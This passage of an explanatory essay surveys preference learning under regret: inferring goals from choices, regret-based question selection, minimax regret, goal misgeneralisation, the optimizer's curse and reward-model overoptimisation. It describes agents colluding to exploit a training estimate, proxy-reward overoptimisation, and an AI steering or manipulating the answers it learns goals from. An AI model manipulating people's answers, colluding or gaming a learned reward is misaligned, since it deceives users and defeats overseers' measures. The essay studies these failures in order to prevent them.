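But the predictor may learn nothing about the options a person doesn't choose. Someone who always watches thrillers would behave the same whether they enjoyed every other genre just as much or hated them all. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no predictor is guaranteed to reduce its average error in the rewards. The system could recommend thrillers, but once they ran out, it would have no basis for recommending another genre.

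Their second model assumes that the learner chooses noisily, taking each action with probability proportional to exp(β × the action's estimated reward). For two actions, this is the logistic formula. The learner's estimates get closer to the truth over time. The predictor counts how often the learner has taken each action and takes logarithms of the frequencies to estimate the rewards. If someone picks thrillers 60 per cent of the time, comedies 30 per cent and documentaries 10 per cent, then with β = 1, thrillers are worth about 0.69 more than comedies, and comedies about 1.10 more than documentaries. Early experiments distort the counts, but their influence fades. If the learner's total error after t steps grows like √t, the predictor's grows at nearly the same rate, so its average error shrinks to zero.

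The result only applies once the learner has tried every action, and the guarantee weakens as the rarest action gets rarer. The predictor also has to know β. Abdel Sadek and colleagues list as an open problem how to find the best action for this kind of learner, but a partial answer follows from their result. If every estimated reward is within 0.1 of the truth, the action with the highest estimate has a true reward at most 0.2 below the best. The faster rate they conjecture remains open.

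Both models assume that the person's true reward stays fixed. Someone who moves from comedies to thrillers may have discovered what they liked all along, or their taste may have changed. The same choices fit both explanations, but the system should discount the earlier ones as mistakes in the first case, while in the second they were correct when the person made them. The paper contains proofs but no experiments with people, so it doesn't show how closely real learning resembles either model.

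### Why behaviour can't separate a goal from mistakes

The problem is deeper when the learner doesn't know how a person's goal leads to their behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this process the planner. It takes a reward function and returns a policy, and it includes all the person's skills, biases and errors. Even if the learner knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it still has to split this policy into a planner p and a reward R for which p(R) equals the policy.

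Any reward will fit a person's observed behaviour, because there is always a planner that ignores the reward and produces that behaviour. For example, suppose Alice has a very strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. Two rewards that are exact opposites in this hand could explain her call. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing to him and expect to lose because he seems so confident.

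Researchers often resolve this ambiguity by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes the planner and the reward, and argue that preferring shorter programs doesn't resolve the ambiguity. Any pair that fits already contains the person's policy, since running the planner on the reward produces it. A few extra lines of code can turn that policy into a trivial pair, such as a planner that always follows the policy and a reward of zero everywhere. The trivial pair is therefore almost as short as the shortest explanation. Reversing both the planner and the reward also adds very little length, so a person who competently pursues a goal is about as simple to describe as one who incompetently pursues its opposite.

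The realistic explanation is probably longer, because it has to specify people's biases in detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what they will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. This part of the argument is a conjecture, and the rest depends on using a programming language whose basic operations are short, but the reversal alone is enough to cause problems.

Comparisons don't avoid the problem, because answers are also behaviour. In the logistic formula, an honest designer with regrets g gives the same answers as a designer with regrets −g who tries to pick the worse plan. A learner chooses the first interpretation only because its formula assumes that people usually prefer lower regret. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a normative assumption, which a learner needs in order to infer what anyone wants but can't establish from observations.

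People still manage to understand one another, which Armstrong attributes in *Figuring out what Alice wants* to shared assumptions about what counts as rational or sincere. He proposes extracting those assumptions and giving them to the learner. A commenter objects that they are no easier to identify than the preferences themselves. Armstrong agrees, but thinks both problems could be solved by looking inside the mind as well as at behaviour. If a person labels one result as better than another in their mental model of a situation, that label is evidence that their actions alone can't provide. The same commenter doubts that neuroscience will make this possible within ten years.

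### Whether expressed regret shows what someone wanted

In *Normative assumptions*, Armstrong suggests that people's feelings and expressions of regret could provide some of the missing information. He means the emotion, rather than the mathematical shortfall. In his example, someone receives either a sword or an iPhone at random. They say they are happy with the sword but unhappy with the iPhone. Without an extra assumption, these are just sounds the person makes in two situations. If the learner assumes that expressed regret reflects what people want, it can conclude that this person values the sword more.

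The assumption still allows for a person who wants the sword but tries and fails to hide that desire. Watching what they do to get one would help. If they repeatedly try to get the sword and then say they are pleased with it, the simplest explanation is that they are competent and want a sword. But people also pretend to like gifts to please a relative, and a commenter on the essay points out that someone who regrets every choice reveals nothing about their preferences. Armstrong accepts that the rule depends on context in complicated ways.

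Another difficulty is that a person may regret a good decision after bad luck. Suppose a commuter can take a train, which always takes 60 minutes, or drive, which takes 30 minutes on nine days out of ten and 120 minutes on the tenth. Driving averages 39 minutes, so it is the right choice for someone who wants to spend the least time travelling. On the tenth day, stuck in traffic, the commuter says they wish they had taken the train.

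The complaint is accurate about the outcome, since two hours is worse than one. But it is weak evidence about the decision, which had the lowest expected travel time and therefore zero regret in the mathematical sense. A learner that treats the complaint as a judgement of the decision could conclude that the commuter plans badly or values predictability more than speed. Train passengers rarely find out how fast the road was, so they have less to regret. An agent that tried to minimise expressed regret could therefore put the commuter on the train every day, adding 21 minutes to the average journey. Armstrong warns against creating a "regret-minimiser" for related reasons, and recommends balancing this assumption with others.

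Separate outcome and regret models make the evidence easier to use. The learner should use the complaint to update g for a two-hour journey, but judge the choice to drive by what the commuter could have predicted that morning. To do this, it needs some record of what the commuter knew. If the commuter had ignored a traffic warning, the same complaint would be evidence of a real mistake. This issue doesn't arise in the gift example because the choice was random.

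### When a person's own wishes define a bias

People sometimes disapprove of what influences them. Someone may keep buying cigarettes while wanting to quit smoking, or be prejudiced and wish they weren't. In *Learning (meta-)preferences*, Armstrong proposes starting with the preferences a person's behaviour reveals and correcting them with a bias term. The person's higher-order preferences determine what belongs in that term, so the learner corrects for the influence of a craving only if the person doesn't endorse it. The person may also want their decisions to have some property they currently lack, such as consistency over time.

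These wishes can conflict. Armstrong describes a diner who orders apple pie instead of blueberry, then switches to blueberry on hearing that there is also cherry. Most people would want to avoid choices like that, because an option they don't take shouldn't affect how they rank the others. But a polite guest who takes the second-largest slice of cake does let the largest slice affect their choice, and has no reason to regret it. The guest needs a preference at a still higher level that allows exceptions for good manners. Armstrong lets higher levels overrule lower ones and stops after a few, partly because an unlimited series might never settle.

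If a person believes that rest is laziness, giving higher levels automatic priority would reclassify every break they take as a bias, even if they are happier and work better afterwards. Armstrong recognises that some form of weighting might be better, but doesn't know how it would work.

The learner also has to find out what the person really endorses. Two people might eat dessert every night and say they shouldn't. One means it, and the other is repeating what their doctor expects to hear. The data are the same, but eating dessert reflects a bias in the first person and a preference in the second. Statements about higher-order preferences are behaviour too, so the learner faces the same problem of an unknown planner when interpreting them. These statements are also unstable. Armstrong and Mindermann cite research in which changing the order of questions changed people's judgements of their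 own values.

An AI that asks the questions could exploit this instability. Armstrong argues in *What does an imperfect agent want?* (2016) that if a person's answers define the goal, the AI has a direct incentive to manipulate them. As one safeguard, he suggests inferring the goal from data the AI can't influence, such as the person's behaviour over the previous year. But if that record doesn't include the person's higher-order preferences, the AI has to guess what they would have endorsed, and its guess may depend on how it imagines asking them.

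### What an extra level can identify

Adding a hidden variable gives a learner another way to explain the same answers, but doesn't show which explanation is right. For example, a person's comparisons reveal the difference in value between two options only relative to the noise in their answers. If a designer wavers between two plans, adding a variable for skill can't show whether the plans are close in value or the designer is careless.

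Questions whose answers depend on a person's skill but not their goal can help the learner tell the two apart. For example, the learner could include pairs of plans in which one is cheaper, fairer and more resilient than the other. Almost any sensible designer should prefer that plan, so choosing the other suggests carelessness. The learner still has to assume that a designer who is careless on easy pairs is equally careless on hard ones. Other hidden variables need their own evidence, such as repeated answers to identify stable disagreement, or a record of what the person knew when they made a choice.

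That evidence lets the learner give careless answers less weight and avoid averaging the goals of people who want opposite things. Without that evidence, the extra variable can still be useful if the learner keeps considering several explanations and remains uncertain about g. If the learner picks just one explanation, it may become more confident than it was with the simpler model, without good reason.

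Comparison data can't determine how to weigh one person's regret against another's. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) asks what it would mean to align a system with "the people" when their preferences differ. Even a perfect model of every resident's choices wouldn't settle whether the town should build A or B, because someone has to decide how the majority's small loss compares with the minority's large one. If the developer doesn't choose this weighting openly, the training method will set it implicitly through Borda count or the choice of a common scale.

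## Choosing questions and actions by the cost of a wrong goal

A learner may not need to know a person's goal fully to choose the right action. Suppose a delivery robot knows that its user dislikes muddy routes, but not whether a muddy metre is five or fifty times as bad as a paved one. If the paved route is only slightly longer, the robot should take it either way. The exact ratio matters only when a wrong guess would change the robot's choice, and how much it matters depends on how much worse that choice would be for the user.

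The cost of a wrong goal is the loss, measured by the true goal, from taking the action that is best for a mistaken goal. The agent doesn't know the true goal, so it has to calculate this loss for each goal that might be true.

### Asking about the costliest confusion

Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, use the cost of a wrong goal to decide what a robot should ask. Their robot describes each path by features, such as speed or distance from other cars. A goal assigns a weight to each feature, and a path's cost is the weighted sum of its features. The robot learns the weights from pairwise comparisons.

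If the user prefers path P to path Q, P can't have a higher cost than Q under the true weights. If the user never made mistakes, this answer would rule out every goal that gives P a higher cost than Q. To allow for mistakes, the program keeps a random sample of possible goals and lowers the probability of those that contradict an answer, instead of deleting them. In the experiments, it assumed each answer was correct with probability 0.85, so a goal that contradicts three answers ends up about 180 times less likely than one that fits all three.

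The program finds the best path for each sampled goal and considers the goals in pairs. If P is best for goal w₁ and Q is best for goal w₂, the regret of acting on w₁ when w₂ is true is a ratio:

r(w₁, w₂) = cost of P under w₂ / cost of Q under w₂

A ratio of 1 means that the mistake is harmless, and a ratio of 2 means that it doubles the cost. The program adds the ratio for the opposite mistake and multiplies the sum by the probability of each goal:

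score = Pr(w₁) × Pr(w₂) × [r(w₁, w₂) + r(w₂, w₁)]

It then shows the user the pair of paths with the highest score. A pair scores high only if both goals are plausible and mistaking one for the other would lead to a bad result.

As written, the formula gives a sum of 2 instead of 0 to a pair of goals that are harmless to confuse. Suppose two goals have the same best path and each has a probability of 0.45. Their score is 0.45 × 0.45 × 2 = 0.405. A third goal has a probability of 0.10, and confusing it with one of the others gives ratios of 2 and 1.2. That pair scores only 0.144, so the program would choose the first pair and ask the user to compare a path with itself. Subtracting 1 from each ratio would fix this. For their driving experiments, Wilde and colleagues used a version of regret that is already zero for a harmless mistake.

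The program uses regret only to choose its questions. It stops after a fixed number of questions, however much regret remains. It then averages the sampled goals, weighted by probability, and returns the best path for that average. Because a path's cost is a weighted sum, this path also has the lowest expected cost.

### Information that changes nothing

Lin and colleagues' work on BOPE showed that an informative answer can leave the agent's choice unchanged, so a rule that seeks only information gain might still ask about the mud. Wilde and colleagues sampled 3,000 sets of weights for a driving task to show how common this is. The errors in the weights were spread evenly, but the errors in the cost of the resulting paths clustered around a few values because many different goals led to much the same driving.

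Ellis, Ghosal and colleagues (2024), in *A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning*, agree that information gain can waste questions, but point out that choosing maximum-regret questions requires computing an optimal path for every candidate goal. They also consider that a developer may want a learned goal to rank all behaviour correctly, or to keep working after a move from a simulator to a real robot. In their method, the developer chooses a measure of how similar two goals are in the respects that matter. The program then asks the question that should make the plausible goals most alike by that measure. Information gain is a special case of this method. They report improvements of up to 85 per cent over information gain in learning rewards that transfer to new settings.

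### What the robot experiments found

Wilde and colleagues compared their way of choosing questions with an information-based method on three simulated tasks. In the first, a car drives on a three-lane road near another vehicle, and four features describe its path. The second is a harder version that adds features such as acceleration and the closest distance to the other car. In the third, a mobile robot crosses a space with 18 areas that the user wants it to use or avoid, so there are 19 weights, one for each area and one for travel time. They ran each driving experiment 200 times, with ten questions per run.

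The experiments measured path error, the extra cost of the learned path as a fraction of the best possible cost. On the simple driving task, the regret questions gave lower error from the second question to the eighth, but the information questions gave slightly lower error at the end. On the harder version, the regret questions brought the mean and median error close to zero by the eighth question. The information questions ended with a median of about 0.05, and a quarter of runs had errors of up to 0.2 or more. The mobile robot found the best path in nearly all trials after five regret questions. With information questions, its median error reached zero after eight, but the mean was still about 0.15.

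The table gives the average probability that a simulated user answered correctly. It also gives the correlation of path error in new scenarios with two errors in the training scenario, first path error and then error in the weights.

| Task | Correct, regret questions | Correct, information questions | Correlation, path error | Correlation, weight error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 0.94 | 0.84 | 0.92 | 0.28 |
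| Harder driving | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.27 |
| Mobile robot | 0.99 | 0.99 | none | none |

Questions chosen by regret were easier to answer because they offer paths that differ greatly in cost. The correlations support judging a learned goal by the behaviour it produces, at least in driving, where the same features matter everywhere. The correlations disappear for the mobile robot because knowing whether the user minds one area is little help in predicting whether they mind another.

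The mobile robot had only 5 to 32 candidate paths per trip. Five perfect answers can distinguish at most 32 options, so the regret questions came close to the best possible speed, but the problem was small. All the users were simulated, and their random weights could even reward a car for not following the road. Wilde and colleagues leave a study with real users to future work.

### Acting before the goal is clear

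The robot may have to act while several goals are still possible. Suppose there is an 80 per cent chance that its user wants a fast delivery and a 20 per cent chance that the user cares more about the lawn. The robot can cut across the lawn (a), go around by the road (b), or take a gravel path along the edge (c).

| Action | Regret if speed matters | Regret if the lawn matters | Expected regret | Worst regret |
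|---|---|---|---|---|
| a: lawn | 0 | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| b: road | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 |
| c: gravel | 3 | 4 | 3.2 | 4 |

The lawn has the lowest expected regret, at 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 2. The minimax regret rule instead selects the action with the smallest worst-case regret, which is the gravel path. The path is not the best action under either goal, but its regret is never more than 4. If the robot can ask a question first, it should ask for a comparison of the lawn and the road, because mistaking either goal for the other leads to a regret of 10. A reliable answer would reduce its regret to zero.

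*Regret-based Reward Elicitation for Markov Decision Processes* (Regan and Boutilier, 2012) applies minimax regret to tasks with many steps. The program is given a model of how actions change the world, but only an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It searches for the reward function within these bounds, and the rival policy, for which the current policy falls furthest short of the rival. It adds this case to a list and finds the policy with the smallest worst-case regret over the list. It repeats both steps until no case gives the current policy a larger regret than the cases already listed.

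The program also uses this calculation to choose its questions. It asks whether one reward is at least the midpoint of its bounds, so either answer halves the range. It picks a reward that has a wide range and that the current policy or the adversary's policy collects often. If neither policy depends on a reward, learning it can't reduce the worst regret. The program can stop asking once the worst regret is acceptably small, because no other policy would do better by more than that amount.

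On random problems with 50 unknown rewards, this method found a provably optimal policy after fewer than 100 questions on average. The total width of the ranges was still 67.8 per cent of its starting value. A program that always asked about the widest range cut the total to 15.6 per cent but reduced regret more slowly. In a server-management task with 900 combinations of state and action, the regret-based program asked about only 12 per cent of them, and regret fell almost to zero after 200 questions. These results are good evidence that an agent can act well without knowing most of the goal, although the simulated users never made mistakes.

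### Training against the wrong goal

An agent can also pursue a wrong goal when its training reward was right, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a mouse rewarded for reaching cheese in a maze. If the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner during training, the mouse may learn to go to the corner. It would then run skilfully to the corner in a new maze where the cheese is elsewhere.

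Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 99 of every 100 training mazes, and reaching it earns a reward of at most 1. A mouse that always runs to the corner then loses at most 0.01 per maze on average, so ordinary training may never correct it. Minimax-regret training adds an adversary that picks the mazes where the agent falls furthest short of the best possible behaviour. The adversary would keep choosing mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the loss can approach 1.

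Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that ordinary training can leave an agent pursuing the wrong goal if situations that would reveal the mistake are rare enough. They also prove that an agent within ε of the lowest possible worst-case regret loses at most ε on average under any mix of the available situations. The second proof assumes the agent can observe everything relevant about its situation.

The researchers tested the idea in three kinds of 13 × 13 maze. In one kind, the cheese was usually in the corner, and in another it was usually on a dish. In the third, the mouse needed keys to open chests and could learn to collect keys for their own sake. They varied the share of revealing mazes in the training distribution from 0.001 to 10 per cent, then tested the agents on mazes that were nearly all revealing.

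Ordinary training needed about 10 per cent of mazes to be revealing in the corner and key tasks, and about 1 per cent in the dish task. In the corner task, every regret-based method worked at 1 per cent. The most effective version edited high-regret mazes to create similar ones and calculated regret exactly by solving each maze. It worked in all three tasks at every nonzero share tested.

Outside mazes, the best possible score can rarely be computed exactly. The practical alternative estimated it from the highest score the agent had ever achieved in a given maze. In the key task, the mazes that reveal a wrong goal have few chests, so the agent rarely achieved a high score by luck. The estimate was therefore often too low, which made the agent's mistakes look harmless. With this estimate, the maze-editing method did worse than ordinary training.

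The method also needs a correct reward in the rare situations where the two goals diverge. A regret model learned from comparisons may have the fewest answers about those situations. The adversary could help find questions worth asking, but the reward was given in these experiments.

Training can also stall when some regret is unavoidable. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe two mazes that look identical to the agent but have the goal on opposite sides. The agent can only guess, so its regret stays high, and the adversary keeps choosing these mazes over ordinary ones in which the agent could still improve. To avoid this, they hold the agent's behaviour fixed in the worst cases, minimise the worst regret over the remaining ones, and repeat. In their experiments, agents trained this way kept learning after standard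 minimax-regret training had stalled.

### Which goals count, and how much caution they justify

Minimax regret ignores how probable each listed goal is. If the chance that the lawn matters more fell from 20 per cent to 1 per cent, cutting across it would have an expected regret of 0.1, compared with 3.01 for the gravel path, but the gravel path would still be the minimax-regret choice. Adding a far-fetched goal can also change the choice. If the lawn route has no regret under the new goal and the other two routes have 12, their worst regret rises to 12 and the lawn route becomes the minimax-regret choice. Leaving out the true goal is worse, because the guarantee then no longer applies. With strict bounds on rewards, a single mistaken answer can exclude the true goal.

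Wilde and colleagues reduce the influence of unlikely goals by weighting regret by probability, but this requires believable probabilities. Regan and Boutilier value minimax regret partly because its bound holds without probabilities. They also argue that it is less cautious than maximin, the rule of choosing the action with the best worst-case value. Suppose that if speed matters, the best route is worth 9 more than no delivery, but if the lawn matters, the best route is worth only 1 more. Every route is then worse for the user than no delivery under one of the two goals, so under maximin the robot stays home. Staying home has a regret of 9 if speed matters, so under minimax regret the robot still takes the gravel path.

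But if the lawn matters, the gravel path leaves the user 3 worse off than having no robot. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, object to regret as a measure of safety because falling short of the best doesn't show whether an agent did harm. They compare the agent's performance with what would happen if nobody deployed it. To measure how serious the harm is, they add a much lower reference point, the value of a simple course of events unrelated to what people want. A robot that knocks over a vase falls slightly below the no-agent level. A catastrophe takes the world much of the way to the lower point, undoing benefits that people already had.

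The rule's choice can also depend on an action it rejects. Suppose the robot could also ride a motorbike across the lawn. This would be 8 better than walking across if speed matters, but would have a regret of 20 if the lawn matters. The worst regret is then 20 for the motorbike, 11 for the gravel path and 10 for walking across the lawn. Minimax regret rejects the motorbike, but adding it as an option makes the robot switch from the gravel path to walking across the lawn.

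### The cost of finding the worst case

Regan and Boutilier could compute minimax regret exactly only for small problems, because the adversary's search needs a yes-or-no variable for every combination of state and action. A faster approximation had an average error well under 10 per cent and took less than three seconds per calculation on the server task. They argue that extra computing is worthwhile if it saves the user's time. Wilde and colleagues used 200 sampled goals in the driving tasks, which keeps the search manageable but can miss the most harmful confusion between goals. In the maze experiments, regret-based training took 80 minutes instead of 40 on the two cheese tasks, and 110 instead of 60 on the key task.

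More computation doesn't help if the estimate of regret is poor. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) finds that current estimates fail to identify difficult situations, especially in larger environments, and reports better results with a new estimate based on negative advantage. Agents can also learn to exploit the estimate they are trained on. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes this problem in PAIRED, an early system that trained a generator of practice levels and two competing agents on an estimate of regret. The agents learned to collude, and the training failed.

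## How optimising a learned goal goes wrong

An agent with a learned regret model acts on an estimate of what someone wants. When it chooses the action with the lowest estimated regret, errors in that estimate can matter far more than their average size suggests. The agent tends to pick actions whose regret it has underestimated by chance. It also moves towards outcomes unlike those in its data, where the model may be badly wrong. If it is still learning, it may influence the answers it learns from.

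### Picking the luckiest estimate

Suppose an agent chooses among 100 grid plans, each with a true regret of 5. Its estimates are right on average, with independent errors that have a standard deviation of 1. The lowest of the 100 estimates averages about 2.5, so if the agent picks that plan, it expects about half the regret it will get. The lowest estimate averages about 3.0 with 30 plans and 4.15 with three.

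*The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) analyses this effect in decisions that rank options by estimated value. The effect causes disappointment, but the choice itself need not be bad. In the example, all the plans are equally good, so the agent loses nothing by picking the one with the highest estimate.

Disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move apart, but more slowly than the original paper reported. Smith and Winkler's 2007 correction considers a choice among three options. When the options' true values are one standard deviation of the error apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 73 per cent of the time and is disappointed by 0.54 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.22 in the original paper. When the values are three standard deviations apart, the decision-maker picks the best option 98 per cent of the time and the average disappointment falls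 to 0.07.

### What Bayesian shrinkage repairs

*The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* quotes Smith and Winkler's remedy. The decision-maker starts with a prior belief about the true values and a description of how accurate the estimates are, combines the two using Bayes' rule, and ranks the options by their posterior means.

Suppose the plans' true regrets follow a bell curve with a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and the estimation errors also have a standard deviation of 1. The posterior mean of each plan's regret is then halfway between 5 and its estimate. The lowest of 100 raw estimates averages about 1.45, which becomes 3.23 after shrinkage. The true regret of the chosen plan also averages 3.23, so on average the plan turns out no worse than predicted.

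Here, shrinkage changes the forecast but not the choice, because halving every plan's distance from 5 keeps the plans in the same order. It can change the choice when some estimates are less reliable than others. If one plan has an estimate of 3 with an error of 1, and another an estimate of 2 with an error of 3, their posterior means are 4.0 and 4.7, so the agent should choose the first plan even though its raw estimate is worse. *Valuing Winners* (2026) also distinguishes correcting a winner's estimated value from minimising regret, and shows that the best correction depends on what the decision-maker wants.

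*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) includes a short proof that the remedy doesn't depend on how the agent chooses. If the estimate is the posterior mean, any policy's expected true reward equals its expected estimated reward. The posterior mean already averages over every true value consistent with the data, so no rule based on the same data can find options that the posterior mean systematically overrates. The proof assumes that the set of available options contains no extra information about their values. The result holds only on average over goals drawn from the prior, so the estimate for one particular designer can still be far off.

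A Gaussian process regret model uses the posterior mean as its estimate, so its estimates are already shrunk towards the prior mean. With comparison data, the posterior is only approximate, so the shrinkage is too. Chance errors are therefore not the main danger for the power-grid program if its assumptions are right.

The disappointment returns if the prior is wrong. Suppose the agent in the last example believes that true regrets have a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1. It then gives its estimates too much weight, shrinking them by only a tenth. It expects a regret of about 1.8 from its chosen plan but gets 3.2.

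A wrong preference model can do more damage because every answer may repeat the same error. If most of the town's residents slightly preferred plan A and a minority had a great deal to lose from it, their pooled answers could favour A. More answers from the same residents would only make the agent more confident in that ranking.

### Leaving the data behind

A regret model can be accurate on average and still lead to a terrible choice. Suppose the training data cover 1,000 kinds of grid outcome equally. The model is exactly right about 999 of them, whose regrets range from 1 to 10. The remaining kind is a grid that fails in every storm, for which the model predicts a regret of 0 when the true regret is 10. The model's average error is only 0.01, yet an agent that minimises predicted regret picks the failing grid every time, with a regret of 10 when it could have had 1.

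The opposite mistake would do much less harm. If the model predicted 10 for a grid with a true regret of 0, the agent would pass over that grid and choose one with a regret of 1. Optimisation makes the agent more likely to act on errors that make bad outcomes look good than on the reverse.

Limiting how far the agent moves from its data limits the damage. Let ε be the average size of the model's errors on the training data. If the agent makes no outcome more than C times as common as it was in training, its average error is at most Cε. Its regret is then at most

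2Cε

above that of the best policy under the same limit. The factor of 2 is there because the agent's own policy may look too good by Cε while a better one looks too bad by the same amount.

In the grid example, ε is 0.01. With C = 2, the agent can do at most 0.04 worse than the best policy that obeys the limit. Choosing one outcome every time requires C = 1,000, which raises the bound to 20. That is larger than any possible loss, so low training error no longer guarantees anything about the agent's performance. Testing the model on new data from the same source wouldn't help much, because the failing grid would again be one case in a thousand.

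*Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a similar case for choosing treatments. The model is accurate, stable and calibrated (its predictions match the average results). The historical data come from random assignment, and the analysts use separate samples to choose and evaluate a treatment. Even so, the model can predict 95 per cent of the largest possible benefit from a treatment that has none. Optimisation moves the decisions into a region with little data, where the model performs much worse. The example is artificial, but the paper argues that sparse data cause the same problem in ordinary linear regression with many variables.

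A regret model may also leave out something the person cares about. *The Principal-Agent Alignment Problem in Artificial Intelligence* (Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives general conditions under which optimising any fixed, incomplete description of preferences leads to arbitrarily large losses. This happens because different goods compete for the same resources. If the grid ratings omit noise, for example, the program may save money by putting generators next to people's bedrooms. More comparisons of cost, fairness, priority service and resilience wouldn't reveal the omission.

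In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue more broadly that, under natural conditions, virtually any objective that judges outcomes rather than actions leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe, because specifying a safe one would take a prohibitive amount of information. A regret model defined on outcomes is an objective of this kind. The power-grid program could test only about 200 designs, all in a simulator, so it was far less capable than the agents they have in mind.

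### Over-optimisation in language models

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how far developers can optimise a learned reward before the true reward falls. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people to label 100,000 pairs of responses. They trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels, then optimised a language model against each proxy.

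They used reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n responses and the proxy picks one. They measured the amount of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the response probabilities before and after optimisation. For best-of-n, this is log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 for 1,000 responses. If d is the square root of the divergence, the gold reward roughly followed

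best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. In both cases, the reward rises and then falls. With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, the best-of-n curve peaks at a gain of 1.25, when d is 2.5 and n is about 1,400. At d = 5, the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it successfully at n = 60,000.

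The gold model always labelled the response it scored higher as better, so over-optimisation can happen even when every label is correct. Larger proxies and more comparisons reduced over-optimisation. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies did little better than chance.

The fall also rules out the simplest explanation, that the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, with both the true reward and the noise following bell curves. In that case, optimisation would select partly for the noise, so the true reward would rise more slowly than the proxy score, but it would still rise. Gao and colleagues conclude that their falling curves need another cause, such as a different kind of noise or a proxy that stops tracking the true reward under optimisation.

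Skipping the reward model doesn't prevent over-optimisation. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024), Rafailov and colleagues studied DPO and similar methods and found that the reinforcement learning formula also fitted these results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold reward. Correcting for response length didn't reduce over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

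Aouad and colleagues examined how the best achievable reward depends on the amount of comparison data. Their gold model had 70 billion parameters, and their proxies had 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons, then tested them on 128 new prompts with 8,192 responses each. For the smallest proxy, the peak reward grew almost exactly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. This formula explained 99.2 per cent of the variation, compared with 80.3 per cent for √M.

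Their theory explains why returns diminish so quickly. If the true rewards of responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the average gain over the original model is at most

σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K, the allowed KL divergence, limits how selective the policy can be. M limits how many responses the agent knows anything about, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. If p were 1, increasing M 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, would raise the limit that the data sets on improvement by only about 37 per cent, from 3.8σ to 5.2σ. Aouad and colleagues suggest that K should grow in proportion to log(pM), because a larger K risks over-optimisation.

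The experiments don't establish the exact curve. For the smallest proxy, log M fitted nearly as well as its square root, and the difference wasn't statistically clear. Aouad and colleagues increased M by adding prompts, with 300 comparisons for each, so the smallest dataset covered two prompts and the largest covered 1,000. The gains may therefore come partly from the wider range of prompts. They also selected from a fixed pool of responses instead of training a language model, and left tests with people to future work.

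In the theory, the proxy is a posterior mean under the correct prior. Allowing more optimisation then can't lower the expected true reward, because the agent can always keep its previous policy and its estimates are right on average. Optimising real proxies harder can lower the true reward, so these proxies evidently don't behave like correct posterior means. For instance, they may be too confident about unusual responses or use the wrong preference formula.

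### Steering the answers

An agent that learns while it acts can also affect which goal it ends up with. In *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020) call a learning process riggable if the agent's actions can push the expected result in a chosen direction. In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor, and treats the answer as final. Success as a banker is worth 10 and success as a doctor is worth 1. If the child knows their mother will say "banker" and their father "doctor", they can determine their own goal by choosing which parent to ask.

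The child would ask their mother even if this carried a one-point penalty whichever career turned out to be right, because they would end up with 9 points as a banker instead of 1 as a doctor. But asking their father would have been better by either career's standard, because it avoids the penalty.

Bayesian learning about a fixed goal can't be steered this way. Take the earlier delivery robot, which is 80 per cent sure that its user cares more about speed than about the lawn. The user answers a question correctly 90 per cent of the time. The robot expects the answer "speed" with probability 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. This answer would raise its belief in speed to 97.3 per cent, while the answer "lawn" would lower it to 30.8 per cent. The average is

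0.74 × 0.973 + 0.26 × 0.308 = 0.80

which is the belief it started with. A different question could produce larger or smaller changes, but the average would be the same. In general, adding up Pr(answer) × Pr(goal | answer) over all answers gives Pr(goal). The robot can choose how much to learn, but it can't expect to learn that speed matters more.

This calculation depends on the robot having a correct model of how users answer. Suppose it words its question so that 95 per cent of users who prefer speed say "speed", but so do 60 per cent of those who prefer the lawn. If the robot still assumes a 10 per cent error rate, its average belief in speed rises from 80 to about 89 per cent, although nobody's preferences have changed. A robot that plans with the same mistaken formula wouldn't foresee this rise, but training by trial and error could still favour the leading wording if it led to higher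 scores.

The protection also fails if a question changes what the person wants. Suppose a vivid description of fast delivery converts half the users who cared about the lawn. The chance that the user prefers speed afterwards is 90 per cent, and the robot can predict this correctly before asking. If its objective is to satisfy the user's final preference, and a preference for speed is easier to satisfy, it has an incentive to give the description. Judging the robot by the user's original preference would remove that incentive, but would also ignore changes that the user had good reasons to make.

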